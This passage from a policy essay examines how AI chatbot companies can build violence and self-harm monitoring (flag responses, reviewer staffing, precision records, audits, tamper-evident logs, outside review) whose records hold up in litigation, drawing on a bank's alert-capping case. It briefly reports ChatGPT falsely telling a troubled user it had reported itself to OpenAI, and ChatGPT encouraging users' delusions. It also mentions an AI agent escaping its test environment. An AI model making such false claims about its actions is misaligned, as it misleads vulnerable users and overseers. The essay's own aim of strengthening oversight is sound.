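The alternative is to let courts use the records and require companies to keep them, as supporters of the 7D effect propose. The earlier model gives a rough comparison. It assumes that the company acts in time on one real case in ten, that the harm costs the company $10 million, and that an unanswered flag adds $2 million to that cost. The table also assumes that all these costs come from lawsuits, and it ignores the cost of monitoring.

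| Rule | Gain from recording a real case | Gain from acting on a recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| No shield and no duty | minus $0.8 million | $12 million |
| Flags excluded from evidence | $1 million | $10 million |
| Complete immunity | $0 | $0 |
| Immunity for companies that monitor | $10 million | $0 |
| Duty to monitor, with a $2 million penalty | $1.2 million | $12 million |

Complete immunity removes any legal reason either to monitor or to avoid monitoring. If only companies that monitor get immunity, nearly all companies will install a classifier but none will have a legal reason to read the results, so a certificate would have to depend on how the company responds to flags. Excluding the flags from evidence performs well in the table only because the victim can still prove the case with other evidence. If the conversations were also excluded, and the company's expected loss fell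 from $10 million to $1 million, the gain from recording would drop to $100,000 and the gain from acting to $1 million.

A duty to monitor preserves companies' full incentive to act and lets victims keep their evidence. It works best when a regulator can describe good monitoring and check that companies are doing it. For a large chatbot service, a regulator could require a classifier for violence and self-harm, a minimum number of reviewers for a given number of flags, and regular tests with planted messages. Such a rule would be harder to write for a danger nobody has seen before, such as a new way for an AI agent to escape its test environment. A company could then meet every requirement and still miss the problem.

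A shield works better when the information comes from voluntary reports and injured people can establish the facts without them. Near misses fit well because they have no victims who need the evidence. An engineer who discovers that a classifier missed threats in Portuguese for three months should be able to warn other companies through a NASA-style database without creating evidence for a lawsuit. Anyone who was hurt could still obtain the scores and conversations from those months.

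Reviewers' notes are the difficult case because they depend on candour and are also the best evidence of what the company knew. If a reviewer writes "credible threat, recommend calling the police" and a manager overrules the recommendation, a rule that kept the note out of court would protect the manager. A victim's family could make its case without the suggestions the same reviewer wrote after the attack for catching such threats sooner. A privilege covering only after-the-fact analysis of what went wrong would protect those suggestions and still let the jury see the original note.

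## How can monitoring be built to hold up when its records are read in court?

Classifier scores and most reviewers' notes are open to discovery today, whatever lawmakers decide about shields later. An AI company therefore needs a monitoring system that it would still want to run if it had to hand over every record in a lawsuit. Such a system has to avoid four failures:

- not looking, so that the company misses dangers it could have found
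- keeping too little, so that neither engineers nor a court can work out what happened
- reporting too much, so that police visit harmless people and real warnings get lost
- leaving flags unanswered, so that a plaintiff can prove the company had a warning and did nothing.

Fixing one failure can cause another. For example, a company could eliminate its unanswered flags by switching off the classifier or by sending every flag to the police.

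### A bank that capped its alerts

The closest precedent comes from banking. U.S. Bank, a large American bank, used software to search transactions for signs of money laundering. From at least 2009 until 2014, it capped the number of alerts the software could raise, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The caps let the bank manage with about 30 investigators.

The bank knew the limits were causing it to miss suspicious activity. From 2007, its staff investigated samples of alerts that had fallen just below the threshold. In November 2011 they concluded that half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious-activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the sampling instead.

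Many of the alerts that the software did raise went unread. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, though some may have been counted twice. The bank had examined fewer than 100 of these customers. The chief compliance officer rebuked a colleague for using email to raise concerns about another gap and removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

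FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty against the bank and later imposed a $450,000 penalty on its former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine. The bank's parent company accepted, in a document published by the U.S. Department of Justice, that it had wilfully broken the law, partly by capping the number of alerts according to staffing levels.

Banks have a legal duty to monitor, which most AI companies lack. Under the civil rules that FinCEN applied, reckless disregard is enough to make a violation wilful. An AI company that did what the bank did would probably not face a fine like this, but it would leave similar documents for a plaintiff to use in a negligence case. The sampling results were so damaging because the bank ignored them. If it had lowered its thresholds in 2011, the same results would have been good evidence that it took monitoring seriously.

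### Decide the response before the flag arrives

Before a company turns on a classifier, it can write down what will happen at each flag level, who is responsible and how soon they must act. At the lowest level, the chatbot might offer a crisis line number and nobody would read the conversation. A middle-level flag might go to a reviewer within 24 hours. For the highest level, the rule might allow one hour and require a second reviewer to decide whether to call the police.

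If a company has written down in advance which flags need human review, a jury can see that a low-level flag went unopened under that policy. The company must still defend the policy, but the unopened flag no longer looks like neglect. Written criteria also give reviewers less reason to report weak cases just to protect themselves. Lange proposes documented protocols of this kind, with escalation procedures and identifiable people responsible for them.

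OpenAI has part of such a system, including structured criteria for its most serious cases, but its public description gives no deadline for reading a flag.

Deadlines create their own risk, because a plaintiff can more easily prove that a company missed its 24-hour limit than that it was generally too slow. A company should therefore promise only what it can do in a bad week. The rule itself can also be wrong. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge suspect's flagged posts. OpenAI says the case did not meet its referral standard, which it has since loosened. Reviewers need to be able to depart from the rule when it gives a bad answer, provided they write down why.

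#### Matching flags to reviewers

Reviewers can't keep meeting a deadline if flags arrive faster than they can read them. If ten reviewers each spend 25 hours a week reading flags, at five minutes a flag, they can read 3,000 a week. If 3,300 arrive every week, the backlog grows by 300 a week and reaches 15,600 after a year. Hiring one more reviewer would prevent the backlog.

OpenAI may have had a much larger gap. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that "cannot keep up" with disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

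A company can also clear the queue by raising the threshold until its staff can review every flag, but that is what U.S. Bank did. It is safer to set the threshold according to the danger and then hire enough people to review the flags. A company that can't hire them may have to raise the threshold anyway. It should then record the reason, keep the scores that fall below the new threshold, and continue sampling those conversations. The company can defend its choice if one in 1,000 of the sampled conversations turns out to be a real case, but not if half of them do.

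No AI developer is publicly known to set its review staffing by a rule like this.

#### A reason for every closed flag

When reviewers close a flag, they can choose a category, such as fiction or anger without a plan, and add a sentence specific to the conversation. These records help the next reviewer and let the company check its own judgement. Suppose it closed 2,000 flags last year as anger without a plan and later learned of violence by two of the users. That is 0.1%, well below the 0.83% reporting threshold in the earlier example where a false report costs $100,000. If it had learned of violence by 60 of them, or 3%, it should have been reporting such cases. The true figure is probably higher, because the company won't hear of every case.

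If writing a reason adds one minute to each flag, the ten reviewers can handle only 2,500 flags a week instead of 3,000. Tired reviewers will also start pasting in the same sentence, and a lawyer who finds "no credible threat" on 500 consecutive flags will ask whether anyone read them.

Some reviewers may write less if the records include their names. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, a 2026 proposal for logging how people contribute to decisions about AI, allows pseudonymous signatures because signing with a real name can expose people to coercion. A company could likewise identify reviewers by number and keep the list of names separately, though a court could still order it to produce the list.

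Software could draft the reasons, but people would have to check them. OpenAI tested the summaries of earlier warning signs that it gives ChatGPT in sensitive conversations. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That is good, but a summary could still invent a weapon or leave out a joke, so the record should also contain the user's own words.

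### Record what a score is worth

As the earlier base-rate arithmetic explains, a score of 0.9 can accompany a tiny chance of violence. A company can help prevent readers from mistaking the score for a probability by storing the measured precision next to it. For example, it might record that reviewers examined 4,000 flags with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 last quarter and confirmed 36 as real threats, or 0.9%. The company should include both counts because, with only 36 confirmed cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.2%.

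Correcting the score itself helps less. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. Hu then applied temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a number *T* chosen to fit examples with known answers:

corrected log-odds = original log-odds / T

If *T* is 2, for example, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). The method cut the models' average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing which items they flagged.

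A correction to a classifier's scores that was fitted to a test in which half the items are harmful doesn't carry over to live traffic. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a score that meant 3 to 1 odds of harm in the test means odds of 3 to 9,999, or about 0.03%, in live traffic. A company needs to measure these figures on its own traffic, for its own categories, and again whenever it changes the classifier.

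A record of the classifier's precision can also hurt the company. If 60% of its flags are correct, the company can hardly say it had no reason to open one. The average may also mislead because a fifth flag on one account is much more worrying than a first, so the company should measure precision separately for repeated flags.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company's reports follow this part of the law and that the data will stay public for at least five years. Annual figures for a whole service are too coarse for interpreting a single score, and no AI developer is publicly known to store a classifier's precision alongside each flag.

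#### Auditing what the classifier missed

Precision does not measure how many cases a classifier misses. In Hu's ranking, the model with the smallest calibration error missed 54% of the harmful items.

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive and other leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. The company "did not see the scale" of the disturbing conversations, according to a passage from the same investigation in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Futurism reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the company's own safety tools could easily have flagged one such user's conversation.

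A company that reads a random sample of unflagged conversations will seldom find a rare danger, and finding none is weak evidence that none were missed. If a sample of 3,000 contains no dangerous conversations, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A million unflagged conversations could still include almost 1,000 missed cases.

Sampling just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank did, finds far more missed cases per conversation read than sampling at random. The classifier in the earlier example missed ten real cases among about 990,000 unflagged conversations. If six of the ten were among the 5,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, reading 1,000 of those 5,000 would find 1.2 real cases on average, while reading 1,000 chosen at random from all 990,000 would find 0.01.

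Sampling just below the threshold would miss a new kind of danger if the classifier scored it near zero. This may have happened with ChatGPT users' delusions if no classifier was looking for them. A good audit therefore combines samples from just below the threshold, a smaller random sample, and complaints from users and families. It also needs reviewers' time, since every real case it finds creates a new flag that someone has to respond to.

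OpenAI's promised reviews of its detection thresholds may not include such an audit, since the letter from O'Leary doesn't mention reading unflagged conversations.

### Prove that nothing is missing

A company can set its retention periods by purpose and publish them before anyone sues. Anthropic already does this in part with the 30-day rule for its most capable models.

One purpose of keeping records of reviewed flags should be to let a court judge what the reviewer did. If the deadline for suing is two years, keeping the records for two and a half years would cover an attack that came a few months after the flag. The company should keep the message and its score for the same length of time, so that neither is left without the other. Longer storage exposes more private conversations to thieves and courts, so the company should keep unflagged conversations for a much shorter time. Writing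 down the purpose in advance doesn't excuse the company for deleting records once it has a duty to preserve them.

Retention rules are little use if someone can change the records undetected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters even one letter. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so editing an old entry invalidates the hashes from that point on.

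A hash-chained log is vulnerable to an administrator who controls all of it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, explains that such a person can rewrite the log from any point and recompute every later hash. They can also delete the most recent entries, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Giving an outside body the latest hash and the number of entries at regular intervals addresses both problems. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a trusted timestamp to its sealed records of AI agents' work.

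The log can keep a message's hash after the company deletes the message. If the user has a copy, a court can compare its hash with the logged one to check whether the copy is exactly what the classifier scored. This would partly solve the problem of scores whose messages have been deleted, without the company having to store the text. European regulators might still treat the hash as personal data.

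Hashing a log can't reveal events that were never recorded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) recommends comparing a system's log with one that the system doesn't write. In an invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of it, so the firm's claim is false. Similarly, an AI company could compare the number of messages its chat servers handled with the number of scores in its log. If the servers handled a million messages and the log has 998,000 scores, the log is missing scores for 2,000 messages.

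A transcript is an especially poor substitute for an independent record. Futurism describes a conversation in which ChatGPT told a troubled user that it had reported itself to OpenAI, which it had no ability to do.

Zhao also explains how to make a company's claims testable. "We take threats seriously" is too vague to test. An auditor can check "In March, a reviewer opened every top-level flag within one hour, under version 3 of our rules" if the company also names the records that would settle it and who writes them. One late flag would disprove the claim, and a missing access log for 12 March would prevent the auditor from confirming it, even if every flag on the other days was opened on time.

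Anthropic's access log is tamper-proof, but no developer is publicly known to apply the same protection to the whole path from score to decision.

### Let outsiders check

In 2008, U.S. Bank's regulator found that nobody had properly validated the bank's monitoring software. When the regulator returned in 2010, the bank had carried out a validation, but the employee who did it was mainly responsible for the software. Lange wants reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer, who can examine its monitoring systems and its estimates of what better monitoring would cost, and publish their findings. A company that said reading more flags was too expensive would then have to show the reviewers its figures.

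In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot of something similar. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, rereading a sample of closed flags would be more useful than checking the monitoring system.

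Outsiders can also test whether a company's safety system responds as promised, without seeing users' conversations. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, sent ChatGPT 450 prompts about risks to teenagers and triggered only two alerts to parents, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. The test doesn't give a detection rate, because many of the prompts may not have called for an alert. If it used an agreed list of messages that should trigger one, it would measure how reliably the whole process works, from the classifier flagging a message to the parent receiving an alert.

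An outside body could hold the records as well as inspect them. That would make it very difficult to delete records secretly, but private conversations could leak from one more place, and lawyers could subpoena one more organisation. A critical report from an outside reviewer is also evidence, so the company has to act on it or explain why not, just as it does with a flag.

#### Keeping research apart from enforcement

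A company may want to know how often its chatbot encourages delusions without opening a case against each user. Its researchers could estimate the rate from a random sample of conversations with names and account numbers removed, while a separate team handles flags on identifiable accounts. Nobody would lose an account because their conversation was sampled. This separation should make the company more willing to look for the problem.

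Some companies already have people read chats for purposes other than enforcement. Citing leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, which partly separates this review from enforcement.

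If a researcher reads what looks like a plan to kill someone on Friday and nobody can identify the user, nobody can help, and a jury may ask why the company arranged things that way. A reasonable compromise is a sealed list of identities that two senior people can open in an emergency, with each opening logged. The company also has to send the research results to whoever sets the thresholds. At U.S. Bank, the people who could have changed the limits had the sampling results but left the limits in place.

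Like monthly totals, research figures can still reach a court as evidence of general knowledge.

### One flag, two records

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help with a letter to his neighbour about a broken fence, then writes, "If he touches it again I'll break his legs." The classifier gives the message a violence score of 0.93. The table compares the record from a system with these designs to a record that contains only the score, which nobody followed up.

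| | Full record | Bare score |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.93, violence classifier, version 7 | 0.93, violence |
| Measured precision | Reviewers confirmed 36 of 4,000 such flags last quarter | None |
| Required response | A reviewer reads it within 24 hours | None |
| Actual response | Reviewer 14 opened it after 19 hours and read the past ten days | None |
| Reason for closing | "Anger over a fence. No weapon, date or preparation. User then asked how to complain to the council. First flag." | None |
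| Follow-up | Any violence flag in the next 60 days goes to a senior reviewer the same day | None |
| Message | Kept for two and a half years | Deleted after 30 days |
| Check on the log | Outside auditor received the latest hash that Sunday | None |

The user triggers no more flags, and five weeks later attacks the neighbour. The neighbour's lawyer can tell a jury that the company with the bare score was 93% sure of violence and did nothing. The company can call a statistician to explain why that's wrong, but it can't show what the message said or how a reviewer would have judged it.

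When the full record is in evidence, the lawyer has to argue that reviewer 14 made a careless decision. The user did threaten a particular person, and some jurors will think that breaking someone's legs is a specific enough plan. The record also proves that an employee read the threat, which the score alone didn't. But the company can use the same record to show that it reviewed the flag promptly, that it had a sensible reason for closing it, and how rarely violence had followed other flags it closed for that reason.

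The full record also gave the company a chance to prevent the attack, which the other record did not. If the user had written about the neighbour again in the fourth week, a senior reviewer would have seen both messages that day.

### Which designs address which failures?

In the last column, "not public" means that no AI developer is publicly known to use the design.

| Design | Not looking | Keeping too little | Reporting too much | Unanswered flags | Use by AI developers |
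|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response fixed in advance | No effect | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | Partly, at OpenAI |
| Flags matched to reviewers | Worse if the company just raises the threshold | No effect | Helps | Helps | Not public |
| Reason for each closed flag | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps | Not public |
| Precision beside each score | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps set priorities | Not public |
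| Audits of unflagged traffic | Helps | No effect | No effect | Worse without more reviewers | OpenAI has promised threshold reviews |
| Retention set by purpose | Helps find slow attacks | Helps | No effect | No effect | Partly, at Anthropic |
| Tamper-evident log | No effect | Helps | No effect | Exposes them | Anthropic, for staff access |
| Outside custody or review | Helps | Helps | Helps if it covers referrals | Helps | Pilot at OpenAI |
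| Research kept apart | Helps | No effect | Helps | Worse without an emergency route | Partly, at Google |

A company with few resources should probably start with the fixed response, enough reviewers, and written reasons, because these three directly address unanswered flags, which do the most damage in court. Audits should come next, since nothing else on the list reliably finds what the classifier misses.

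None of these designs helps a developer that makes bad decisions. If the Tumbler Ridge families are right that someone senior at OpenAI overruled its investigators, a better log would only have recorded that decision more clearly.
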